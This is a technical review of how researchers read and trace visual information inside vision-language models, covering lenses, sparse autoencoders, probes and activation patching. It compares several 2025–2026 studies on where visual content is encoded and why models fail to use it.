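Krojer and colleagues compared the first three lenses on 15 models, nine they had trained and six off-the-shelf. At each of several layers, they took 100 random patches. For each patch, they gave GPT-5 the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the top five words from a lens. They counted the visual token as interpretable if GPT-5 classified at least one of the words as related to the image. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens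 and 24% with the logit lens.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict on 84.4% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.68 implies a chance agreement of about 51%. Researchers usually call a kappa of this size substantial, but the judge and the human raters, who invented one of the lenses, still disagreed on about one case in six.

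Earlier work had suggested that visual tokens are rarely readable when they enter the language model. The comparison shows how much that conclusion depended on the lens and the model. The embedding lens found words for 34 to 62% of visual tokens in the models built on OLMo, a language model, but for fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2. With the logit lens, the share was below 25% in the early layers of all nine trained models, then reached 60 to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo ones. With LatentLens, it stayed between 60 and 85% at every layer in almost all of the nine models.

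The off-the-shelf models varied more, from 86% for Molmo-7B-D down to 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced much of this drop to "hub neighbours", a few stored vectors that were the closest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. They removed the hubs by rescaling every coordinate to the same average and spread, separately for visual tokens and for text. The three worst-affected models then scored roughly 50 to 80% across all layers. The low scores had come largely from the lens, so the 68% average is probably too low by the study's own standard.

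Nouns make up 45 to 50% of the matched words, colour words 5 to 6% in early layers and about 3% in late ones, and words for shape and texture less than 1%. This is partly because Visual Genome's descriptions emphasise objects. For the banana photograph, "banana" is therefore a much likelier match than "green", and the lack of a colour word among the top five matches is poor evidence that the visual tokens contain no colour information.

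The study also helps to explain why visual tokens are readable. The encoder does not need to have learned from captions. With LLaMA3 as the language model, 77% of the tokens from DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, were readable with LatentLens, against 62% for SigLIP. The connector's training matters much more. When Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was, the readable share fell from 72% to 38%, and the five closest matches had nothing in common with those of the captioning model. A single linear map trained on captions did as well as the usual three-layer connector. Training on captions therefore seems to find a simple mapping between vision and language spaces that already have a similar structure.

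The exact words are less reliable than the general topic. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the same connector with a different random seed, only half of the top five matches stayed the same, though the new ones were similar in meaning.

### A disagreement about early layers

In the language models that Krojer and colleagues studied, visual tokens at the input mostly resemble text representations from the middle layers. With OLMo and SigLIP, the majority of the closest matches for input-level visual tokens came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was in. All six off-the-shelf models showed some version of this jump to later layers.

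A likely reason is that a word starts as a vector that is the same in every sentence and gains context over the first few layers, while a visual token already has context from the encoder. By layer 4, a word's vector often has a cosine similarity below 0.4 with its starting vector. In the frozen language models, the same measure for visual tokens often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers. The pattern is weaker in Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images. At the input, its visual tokens matched text vectors from layer 4, and by the end of the network they had changed almost completely.

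In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b language model with a linear map, then examined the visual tokens with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each of a model's vectors from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, comes with a short description of the text that activates it. They used a separate autoencoder for each layer, trained on Gemma's vectors as it processed text.

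At every layer, Venhoff and colleagues measured how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the visual tokens, how many features it needed, and whether the features made sense. For the last measure, they discarded features that responded to too many images or texts, then took the three most active remaining features across all the visual tokens of an image. GPT-4o judged whether any of these features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image. All three measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26. They concluded that visual tokens are misaligned with the early layers and become language-like only in the middle to late ones.

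Both findings could be true of the same model, because the two methods compare visual tokens with different text. The autoencoder for layer 2 was trained only on text at layer 2, so it can recognise a visual token there only if the token resembles text at that layer. LatentLens can match the token with text from any stored layer. If a visual token enters the model resembling text from layer 10, LatentLens can interpret it immediately, but the autoencoders will fail on it until the later layers, where the text they were trained on resembles it.

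This explanation is an inference from the methods and may be incomplete. The jump in Krojer and colleagues' models mostly leads to layers a quarter to half of the way through, whereas layer 18 of 26 is more than two thirds of the way. Vector length may account for some of the difference, because Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens were often ten to a hundred times as long as text tokens. Cosine similarity ignores length, but an autoencoder's error is a squared distance, so a long vector can produce a large error even if it points in a familiar direction. The studies also used different language models and judges. Running LatentLens on Gemma, once with all layers and once with only the matching layer, would show how much of the difference the choice of text explains.

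Searching all layers makes sense if a researcher wants to know whether a visual token contains content that resembles the meaning of a word. The same-layer comparison is more informative about whether an early layer can use that content, at least in a frozen language model, because each layer's weights were trained on text representations at that layer.

### The Jacobian lens and the face that was text

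Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that accepts images. In their introduction, they list "the model recognizing an image of a face" among the things the lens reveals, but the face was evidently drawn with keyboard characters, so the model processed it as text rather than as visual tokens from a vision encoder. In the appendix, they call this example the ASCII-face prompt and locate one reading at the space after the row with the eyes.

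In this example, the Jacobian lens recovered something that no single character contains. It returned a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens returned mostly noise. But the example is text, as are the experiments in the body of the paper, so it doesn't show that the lens works on photographs. On images, the paper offers mainly a prediction. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model's internal reasoning may favour concepts that have words because words are its only output, and that a model able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart.

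In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens gave noisy and largely uninterpretable readings, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the content is missing there or the lens fails to find it. LatentLens found readable visual tokens at the input of other models, so anyone using Gurnee and colleagues' lens on images would need to check whether it fails to find content in the early layers. Their lens also covers only part of what an activation contains, since most of the variation in Sonnet 4.5's activations lies outside the directions the lens can match to words.

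### The absent lamp

A post on the forum LessWrong from July 2026, *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, applied the Jacobian lens to photographs. It used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open adapter-based model from 2023 with a known bias towards "yes". Asked "Is there a lamp in this image?" about 39 images without a lamp, the model answered "yes" 39 times. It also answered "yes" 39 times when the object was there, so its answer didn't depend on the image at all. (The post speaks of lamps throughout, but the images cover 13 categories and one later question was about a phone and a car, so the absent object seems to have varied.)

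The lens gave a different picture. The post recorded how high the word for an object ranked among the model's 32,000 vocabulary entries when the lens read the visual tokens, with 1 as the strongest:

| Object | Median rank, Jacobian lens | Rank, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the image | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent, named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent, not named in the question | 430 | 3,142 |

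The visual tokens thus contained information that separated present objects from absent ones, even when the model output "yes" for both. The logit lens gave the same order with wider gaps, so the finding doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens. The logit lens is older and needs less compute, and it would have been enough for this experiment.

The post then tested the model with forced-choice questions such as "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", with the options in both orders. The model answered 75 of 78 questions with exactly the right word. In two of the other three, it said "Dalmatian" where the option was "dog", so its only real error was calling a phone a car. The model could therefore use what it had encoded about these objects when the question forced a comparison.

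The post concludes that the false "yes" was not a failure of perception, which is a fair reading for these images. But a forced choice is easier than a yes-or-no question in one respect: the model only has to find which of two words fits better, so a constant bias towards "yes" cancels out. A yes-or-no question needs a cut-off for how strong the evidence for a lamp must be before the answer is "yes". The post also reports how far the model leaned towards "yes" over "no" at each layer. The lean began to grow around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20. The curves for present and absent objects were almost the same, so the difference at the visual tokens had barely affected the decision.

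The test covers one old model and 39 core images, with a single deterministic answer to each question. It shows that a model can give a false answer that does not match the content readable from its visual tokens, but it does not measure how often this happens in current models, many of which lack such a strong bias towards "yes".

### Errors that a reading needs to rule out

A lens always returns some word, because even a random vector has a nearest neighbour, and someone who knows what the photograph shows tends to find the results meaningful. A single rank can also be misleading. Rank 430 in a vocabulary of 32,000 is above nearly 99% of the entries, yet in the lamp test it belonged to objects that were in neither the image nor the question. Many entries are word fragments or punctuation, which an ordinary noun easily outranks. The important measure is the difference between the rank of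 a present object and the ranks of comparable absent ones. This comparison is even more necessary when a lens takes the best rank over hundreds of patches and many layers, because every word then gets thousands of chances to score well.

An untrained or barely trained connector provides another baseline. After only 100 training steps on a total of 800 examples, the judge still found about 12% of Krojer and colleagues' visual tokens interpretable, compared with 72% at the end of training. The 12% is low enough to show that the final figure isn't mostly luck, but it is well above zero.

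Some words score highly whatever the image contains. The hub neighbours in LatentLens are one case, and the LessWrong post met another when it applied the Jacobian lens inside the CLIP encoder, before the language model. There it could pick the right word from 45 candidates only after averaging over patches and correcting each word's score $s$ for its usual level:

$$s'(w, \text{image}) = s(w, \text{image}) - \text{mean}_{\text{images}} \, s(w)$$

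If "background" scores 8 on every image and "banana" scores 5 on this one but 1 on average, the correction changes the reading from "background" to "banana". Even without the correction, a researcher can detect the problem by showing the judge words from one image with a patch from another. If the judge accepts nearly as many mismatched pairs as matched ones, the words carry little information about the image.

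Words from the question can leak into the visual tokens. In the lamp test, naming an absent object raised its median rank from 430 to 111, or from 3,142 to 282 with the logit lens. This was possible because the question came before the image. In a standard language model, placing the image first prevents this leak. Object names in a system prompt or earlier turn can leak in the same way, so they should be left out too. If the question has to come first, comparing the object's rank with and without its name in the question measures the leak.

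Judges can be lenient, and their instructions make a large difference. Krojer and colleagues' prompt accepted words for something visible in the marked region, a related idea (such as an emotion or activity), or something elsewhere in the image. The first kind accounted for about 65 to 75% of the interpretations. A match elsewhere may be valid, because the encoder spreads information between patches, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular token represents the object under it. Allowing five attempts per token also raises the lens's score. If each word independently had a 10% chance of seeming related, at least one of the five would seem related $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$ of the time.

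Under this lenient test, 38% of the tokens from the connector trained to answer "top" or "bottom" passed, on a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside" that are true of a great many patches. A stricter test would accept only words for things in the marked region, score how specific they are, and have people check a sample without knowing which lens produced the words. Adding context is not an easy fix, because full phrases led Krojer and colleagues' judge to find associations that weren't there. They gave it single words instead, although the phrase improved on the word alone in 64% of the 50 cases they checked by hand.

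Finally, the model may make no use of a readable word. DINOv2's visual tokens were about as readable as those of the other encoders, but the models built on them wrote much worse captions. Krojer and colleagues did not study how their readings affect what a model does. The Jacobian lens is built from effects on the output, but it averages them over many prompts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, and the name of the language appeared in the readings about equally often in four kinds of task. With a Spanish passage, they replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same readable word affected some answers and not others,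 so a researcher who wants to explain a particular answer has to alter the vector during that task.

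## Finding visual content that has no word

A lens returns words, so it can find only visual content that some word fits. For the banana photograph, it may return "banana" and possibly "green". It has no entry for the exact curve of the fruit or the angle at which it lies on the table, though someone could reasonably ask about either. Visual content is nameable if the language has a settled word for it, as it does for a bicycle's pedal. Most people have no word for the joint between a bicycle's head tube and top tube, though they could point to it on two different bicycles.

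### How much of a vector the words account for

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* roughly estimates how much a word-based reading leaves out. The Jacobian lens gives every vocabulary entry a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors as closely as they could from a small set of these directions, typically about 25, and compared the result with a reconstruction from the same number of random directions. The word directions accounted for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer (variance here is the total squared variation of the vectors around their average).

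The paper gives no evidence that the other 90% is wordless perception. The vectors came from text, not photographs. When the researchers broke the vectors down with a sparse autoencoder, the features outside the word directions were mostly syntax and bookkeeping. The 90% figure also depends on the cap of 25. The vocabulary has more entries than the vectors have coordinates, so without a cap the word directions might rebuild almost any vector.

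Variance also doesn't measure importance. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 but no later layer uses it, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and determines the answer. Their variances are 100 and 1, so the coordinate that matters has about 1% of the total. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Sonnet 4.5. They split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part made of word directions, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and swapped in another one. Swapping along the small part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping along the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. But naming a sport is the kind of task the word directions were built to capture, so the result doesn't show whether the remainder matters for comparing two shapes.

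### Four methods that do not start from a vocabulary

A representation probe is usually a linear classifier. If $h$ is a visual token and the researcher wants to recover some property with a few possible values, the probe learns a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$P(\text{value} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

A probe can test for a property that has no word in the model's vocabulary, as long as there are labels for it. For example, *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) probed four open models for the slant of a textured surface, a continuous quantity that words describe poorly. The vision parts encoded the slant, and the results suggested a bottleneck between vision and language.

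Direct comparison needs no training at all. To find which of four points in one image matches a reference point in another, a researcher takes the visual tokens $R$ around the reference and the tokens $O$ around each option, and computes

$$\text{MaxSim}(R, O) = \sum_{r \in R} \max_{o \in O} \cos(r, o)$$

The method matches each reference token to the most similar token in the option, then selects the option with the highest total similarity. But the researcher has to supply the locations.

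Independent component analysis looks for directions without any labels. The textbook illustration is a room with several people talking and several microphones, each of which records a different mixture of the voices. The method recovers the voices by assuming that they are statistically independent. For visual tokens, it treats each vector as a mixture,

$$h \approx \bar{h} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \, a_i$$

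where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector, the $a_i$ are fixed directions called axes, and the scores $s_i$ differ from token to token. The algorithm first rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, then rotates the axes until the scores are as independent as it can make them. A researcher finds out what an axis stands for by looking at the image patches with the highest scores on it.

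A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds each vector from a few directions, but the directions it can find depend on its training data. The autoencoders Venhoff and colleagues used were trained on text, so researchers looking for visual content that has no word would have to train one on visual tokens instead.

Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, applied independent component analysis to Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They showed each model 740 photographs with no text, ten for each of 74 kinds of object, and extracted 740 axes per layer. They counted an axis as object-selective if most of its 100 highest-scoring tokens lay on the same kind of object. They counted it as position-selective if the coordinates of those tokens varied by less than the size of one token's region.

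In Qwen, one axis picked out broccoli, another zebras, another the upper left of the frame and another black surfaces. Object-selective axes were common in the early layers of all three models and rarer in the middle ones. They became more common again in the late layers of Gemma and LLaVA but not in those of Qwen, where position-selective axes became much more frequent. Qwen's late layers may still have encoded the objects, with the information spread over many axes.

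"Zebra", "black" and "upper left" are all words. The method found these axes without a vocabulary, but the researchers could identify them only because people had labelled the objects or could describe the patches. Position is the most convincing example of content without a word, since no word gives a patch's exact coordinates. The criterion for objects is rather loose, because the 100 tokens can all come from one photograph, which supplies 256 to 576. An axis that responds to one particular zebra would therefore count. Kitano and colleagues add that the axes are not unique and may not mean the same thing on new images, and that they did not test whether any axis affects the model's answers.

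### Encoders that beat the models built on them

The evidence that models leave visual information unused begins with *Hidden in plain sight* by Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025). They chose six tasks that require looking rather than knowledge, such as matching a point between two images or judging which of two objects is nearer. They attached each of four vision encoders, unchanged, to the same language model, and compared each combined model's answers with what they could read directly from its encoder.

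The encoder scored higher than the full model every time. With DINOv2, direct comparison matched points between two views of a scene 82% of the time, while the full model did so 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. On depth, the scores were 89% and 65%, and the full model still scored 60% with a blank image. On most tasks, the pattern of letters the model chose was also much the same for real and blank images.

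Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. Directly comparing the visual tokens still worked after the connector and through most of the language model, so the information had survived that far. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the start of the prompt helped only a little. Fine-tuning helped more, and on most tasks tuning the language model helped more than tuning the same number of weights in the encoder or connector. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the language model also refines the visual information it receives.

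The comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because the researchers chose a suitable readout for each task and supplied the locations of the points. The full model had to find the drawn markers and interpret the question itself. Still, this advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 82% and 17%, and Fu and colleagues left open why the language model failed to use the visual information it had.

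### Named and unnamed points, shapes and faces

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *VLMs Need Words* that the language model compares things by naming them and struggles when they have no name. They tested this with matching tasks, in which the model sees a reference point marked "REF" in one image and has to pick the match from four lettered options in another.

For points on real objects, the researchers used SPair-71k, a dataset that marks the same parts on different photographs of 18 kinds of object. They sorted the points by hand into named ones, such as pedals and handlebars, and unnamed ones, such as the junction of handlebar and stem. This gave them about 11,000 questions about each group. For shapes, they compared stars, circles and eight other common outlines with random closed curves called squiggles. For faces, they compared celebrities the model could identify with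 invented people. An image generator made four pictures of each person, in different poses and lighting.

Each model answered directly, with no room to write anything first, and again after an instruction to think step by step. The third score came from direct comparison of the visual tokens, which Shahgir and colleagues call a representation probe. For Qwen3-VL-8B the results were:

| Task | Direct answer | Step by step | Probe | Probe's lead over the better answer |
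|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named keypoints | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 points |
| Unnamed keypoints | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 points |
| Known shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 points |
| Unknown shapes | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% | 29.0 points |
| Known faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% | 7.6 points |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% | 8.4 points |

The probe itself did worse on unnamed keypoints, so those questions were harder to begin with, and the probe's lead over the model matters more than raw accuracy. That lead was about four times as large for unnamed keypoints as for named ones, and it was larger for unnamed keypoints in six of the eight models tested. The exceptions, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, answered at chance on unnamed keypoints and could barely do the task. The evidence from faces is weaker, with a difference of under one point for this model, although it was almost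 ten points for Qwen3-VL-2B. For known shapes, the model's accuracy was already at the ceiling, which left no room for the probe to lead.

Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy by 20.8 points on named keypoints but only 9.8 on unnamed ones. When a point had a name, the model wrote it down, named the options and picked the one that matched. In one failure on an unnamed point, it described two of the options on a car as "the top of the rear window", although one was at the bottom, and chose the wrong one. On squiggles, the written descriptions were harmful. Qwen3-VL-8B lost almost 20 points when it reasoned step by step, and a smaller Qwen3-VL model justified a choice by a "roof-like" structure that Shahgir and colleagues classify as a hallucination.

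They also applied the logit lens to the shapes. For a star, Gemma-3-12B's visual tokens read as unrelated words for about thirty layers, then as "triangle" and "pointed", then as "star" and finally "five". A squiggle gave "legs". To put a number on the difference, they collected the top words for each of two shapes, $A$ and $B$, and computed the Jaccard distance:

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

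If one shape gives {star, pointed, line} and the other {circle, round, line}, they share one word out of five, so the distance is 0.8. Two shapes that give identical words have distance 0. Known shapes and faces were consistently further apart than unknown ones.

Direct comparison doesn't always beat the model's own answers. On matching paintings by style, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0% with step-by-step reasoning on painters it could identify, while the probe scored 68.2%. Gemma-3-12B's answers beat the probe on both familiar and unfamiliar painters. Style is spread across a whole painting, and a fixed similarity score may be a poor way to measure it, so a low probe score is weak evidence that the information is missing.

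### Teaching names, and teaching the task

If missing names cause the failures, supplying names should help. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to name ten squiggles. Each training example was a single image with at most two shapes, so the training involved no matching between images. The team tried ordinary nouns ("anchor"), human names ("Mary") and random strings ("0QK2Z2") as names, then tested the models on the original matching task.

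| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names helped, including the meaningless ones. Qwen began using the names in its reasoning, writing that the reference was a brick, that option D was a brick, and that the answer was therefore D. But the training also made the models practise telling these ten squiggles apart, and the probe's accuracy rose afterwards. Some of the gain may therefore come from visual tokens that better distinguish the squiggles, rather than from having a word for each one.

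In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same models without using names, on 1,000 matching questions about squiggles. They then tested the models on new squiggles and on small mazes, which are made of right angles and look nothing like squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 29% to 99% on new squiggles as complex as those in training, and from 34% to 99% on 4-by-4 mazes. Accuracy after fine-tuning was lower on more intricate shapes, reaching 61% on the most complex squiggles and 63% on 10-by-10 mazes, up from below 30% on both.

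This is evidence that the model can match shapes without using words. A model that could match shapes only by recalling their names would have had nothing to recall for a maze, since nobody had taught it any names. Logit lens results support this. After this training, the shapes gave less distinct words (a lower Jaccard distance) than after training on ordinary nouns, yet accuracy was higher, at 98.7% against 86.0%. These results don't rule out that the model invented an internal code for each shape, but such a code would not be a word.

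It is less clear what transferred to photographs. After training on squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B improved by 15.7 points on named keypoints but only 5.7 on unnamed ones. A general skill at visual comparison should have helped at least as much on the unnamed ones. Part of the improvement may come from learning the task's format of markers and letters. But the trained model also got somewhat better at describing the differences between two scenes in its own words, a task that uses no letters.

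### A dispute over what the missing name explains

Zhang (2026) objects in *Seen but Unsaid* that the probe in *VLMs Need Words* had an unfair advantage. It compared tokens at locations the researchers supplied, while the model had to find them itself. Zhang built a similar squiggle task and trained a probe only on the vector at the answer position, where the model produces its letter, so the probe had no more information than the model.

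In Zhang's task, the matching squiggles were exact copies. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the questions correctly, the probe at the answer position reached 64%, and direct comparison at the supplied locations reached 100%. We can learn little about the model from the 100% figure. Direct comparison was already nearly perfect at the output of the vision encoder, because identical pixels give nearly identical vectors.

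The fairer probe still beat the model, by almost the same margin with or without names. After Zhang also corrected the model's answers for any general preference for certain letters, the probe led by 21 points on squiggles and 19 on nameable shapes. Names raised both the model's and the probe's accuracy. With nameable shapes, the model could name the reference and find the letter of a named shape. Those two skills should have given about 82% accuracy on the question that combined them, but the model scored 63%.

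The same model scored 99.7% on known shapes in the earlier study, which shows how much the drawings and answer format matter. With a score that high, the earlier study could not have detected a gap for them. Zhang's objection is therefore serious for shapes, but it doesn't undermine the keypoint result, because Zhang compared nameable and unnameable content using only drawn shapes. Both studies conclude that names help a model answer, but they differ on whether missing names explain why it fails to use what its vectors contain.

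On photographs from SPair-71k, the fairer probe found no hidden answer. It scored 43% at the answer position, while Qwen3-VL-8B itself scored 44%. A readout of the visual tokens at the supplied locations scored 16 points higher than the probe. So for real objects, the visual tokens contained information that did not reach the position where the model answers.

### Could the model use what a probe finds?

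Everything a probe recovers from the visual tokens was already in the pixels, and a large enough classifier could recover it from the image file, so it is fair to ask what finding it inside the model means. One concern is that the probe might learn the task from its training examples or pick up an irrelevant cue. Also training it on shuffled labels gives a baseline for the first problem, and greying out the image tests for the second. When Zhang greyed out everything except the drawn markers, the readout for one model matching points between views of a scene still scored 78%, compared with 80% on the full images. Most of that score came from the markers, so Zhang switched to images without them.

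Even a sound probe may detect a signal that the model doesn't use. To test this, Zhang edited the vector at the answer position, either deleting the part that the probe relied on or making it two to four times as strong. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, both on squiggles, where the model mostly failed, and on matching views of a scene, where Qwen3-VL-8B was right 77% of the time. The model evidently reached its correct answers on the scene task in some other way. A probe can therefore agree with most of a model's answers without detecting anything the model used to produce them.

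Fine-tuning shows that a model can learn to use the information. Zhang trained about 0.02% of Qwen3-VL-8B's weights, in attention components that compare the two images, and accuracy on SPair-71k rose from 43% to 71%. Training a similar number of randomly chosen components in the same layers raised it to 68%, so most of the gain didn't depend on picking the right ones. However, the model may have had no way to use the information before it was trained on 2,000 examples.

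Interventions that require no training provide better evidence on that point. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy in four model families by using the models' deep-layer attention to highlight the relevant part of the image. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, combined such an intervention with an estimate of how often errors involve unused evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model called a red traffic light green, for example, they checked whether its visual tokens over the light favoured "red" over other colours. Their probe builds on the logit lens, so it covers only content that has a word. It found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

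A probe can also find evidence that isn't there. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues ran it again on images in which they had made the evidence less visible, for instance by blurring the object. They assume that the probe comes up empty at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as it does on these obscured images. That gives a lower bound:

$$\text{share of errors with evidence present} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing in the original image})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing in the obscured image})}$$

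Both probabilities are calculated over the model's errors. For LLaVA, the first is 15.6%, and the published lower bound of 77.5% implies that the second is about 69%. This means the probe still indicated evidence in roughly three out of ten obscured images, and the bound assumes that all of these were false alarms. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%.

Increasing the models' attention to the object in question corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. The untrained models could therefore use at least some of the information that the probe detected when they attended more to the object.

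## Tracing the route from image to answer

Suppose a model correctly calls the green banana green, and a probe has found the colour in the visual tokens over the fruit. Attention must then have carried the colour to the last position, where the model predicts its next word. It might have carried the colour there directly, or first to the question's tokens and from there to the last position. Anyone who wants to correct what a model takes from an image needs to know which route the colour took, because a fix applied to an unused route may do nothing.

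Lenses and probes can't establish how information travels from the image to the answer, so researchers alter the model's computation as it runs, either by blocking attention between chosen positions or by copying internal vectors from one run into another.

### Blocking attention

In an attention knockout, a tester prevents some positions (for example, the last one) from reading others (for example, all the visual tokens). An attention layer first computes a raw score $S_{ij}$ for how strongly position $i$ should read position $j$, and softmax then turns the scores into weights. The tester changes the scores in between:

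$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\,(S_{ij} + M_{ij}), \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \text{ if the pair is blocked, otherwise } 0$$

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights, and a knockout usually covers all of them. Researchers can apply it to one layer, a few neighbouring layers or the whole network, then measure how far accuracy or the probability of the original answer falls.

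Knocking out attention to the visual tokens increases the remaining attention weights, because they must still sum to one. If the last position gave 20% of its attention to the visual tokens, 50% to the question and 30% to everything else, the knockout raises the last two shares to 62.5% and 37.5%. It therefore removes the image and increases the influence of everything else, and either change could lower accuracy. A control that blocks a similar amount of attention to other positions helps separate these effects.

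### Copying vectors from another run

Activation patching needs a pair of inputs that differ only in the detail of interest. For the banana, the procedure is:

1. Take a photograph of a green banana and one of a yellow banana, with the same question, and check that the model answers both correctly.
2. Run the yellow photograph and store the vectors at every position and layer.
3. Run the green photograph, but at one layer overwrite the vectors at chosen positions with the stored ones.
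4. Let the model finish, and record the probability of "yellow".
5. Repeat for other positions and layers.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, scale the result so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it had the full effect of changing the image:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{other}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

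All three terms are probabilities of the other image's answer, here "yellow". Say the model gives "yellow" 5% on the green photograph and 90% on the yellow one. If copying the question's vectors at layer 20 raises it to 73%, the restoration score is $(0.73 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 0.80$. A full set of invented results for a 36-layer model might look like this, with the score in brackets:

| Vectors copied | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layer 35 |
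|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens | 88% (0.98) | 11% (0.07) | 5% (0.00) |
| Question tokens | 5% (0.00) | 73% (0.80) | 7% (0.02) |
| Last position | 5% (0.00) | 22% (0.20) | 90% (1.00) |

In this model, the colour starts in the visual tokens, moves to the question tokens by layer 20 and ends up at the last position. If the last position had taken the colour directly from the visual tokens, the middle row would have stayed near zero, and the top row would have stayed high until the bottom row rose.

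The high scores at the two ends are nearly inevitable. Where the image enters only at the input, copying all the visual tokens before the first layer amounts to swapping the photographs, and copying the last position's vector after the final layer copies the answer. The evidence about the route comes from the scores in between. As a control, the tester can copy vectors from a second photograph of a green banana. If this also makes "yellow" more likely, the patch is disturbing the model rather than transferring a colour.

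### One token or many

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra and colleagues used both methods on the six models whose designs they compared. In Chameleon-7B and Chameleon-34B, the median cosine similarity between image and text vectors stayed below 0.10 at every hidden layer. In Emu3 it began around 0.2 and fell to 0, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. Chameleon and Emu3 can still answer questions about images, so something must connect their image and text vectors.

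Most of that information passes through the end-of-image token, which separates the image from the text after it. Between layers 2 and 6 of Chameleon-7B, this token received 40 to 50% of the attention from text positions to the image part of the input. In Emu3, it received over 30 to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, it received 10 to 20% up to layer 13 and less than 10% after that.

However, attention alone would have been misleading. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token received 66 to 86% of the attention, yet its vector contained almost no information about what the image showed. Serra and colleagues tested this by using a token's vector to find each image's 30 nearest neighbours, then counting how many showed the same kind of object. The share was near zero for the last image token and above 40% for the end-of-image token.

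They then blocked text positions from reading either the end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it:

| Model and test | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | All image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions (VQAv2) | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions (MS-COCO) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
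| LLaVA, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, the end-of-image token matters more than all the others together. Serra and colleagues say the same of Emu3, but their figures show the reverse on questions, so Emu3's image information is less concentrated in that token. LLaVA doesn't need the end-of-image token, and neither do Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. LLaVA's score of 0.00 on questions after the knockout is suspicious, though, because VQAv2 has many yes-or-no questions, and a model that had only lost access to the image should still get a fair number right. The knockout probably also broke the model's ability to answer.

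Patching gives cleaner evidence. Serra and colleagues showed the models a photograph of an animal, had them complete "This animal is a", and replaced the end-of-image vector with one from a photograph of a different animal. The other animal became the more likely answer in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

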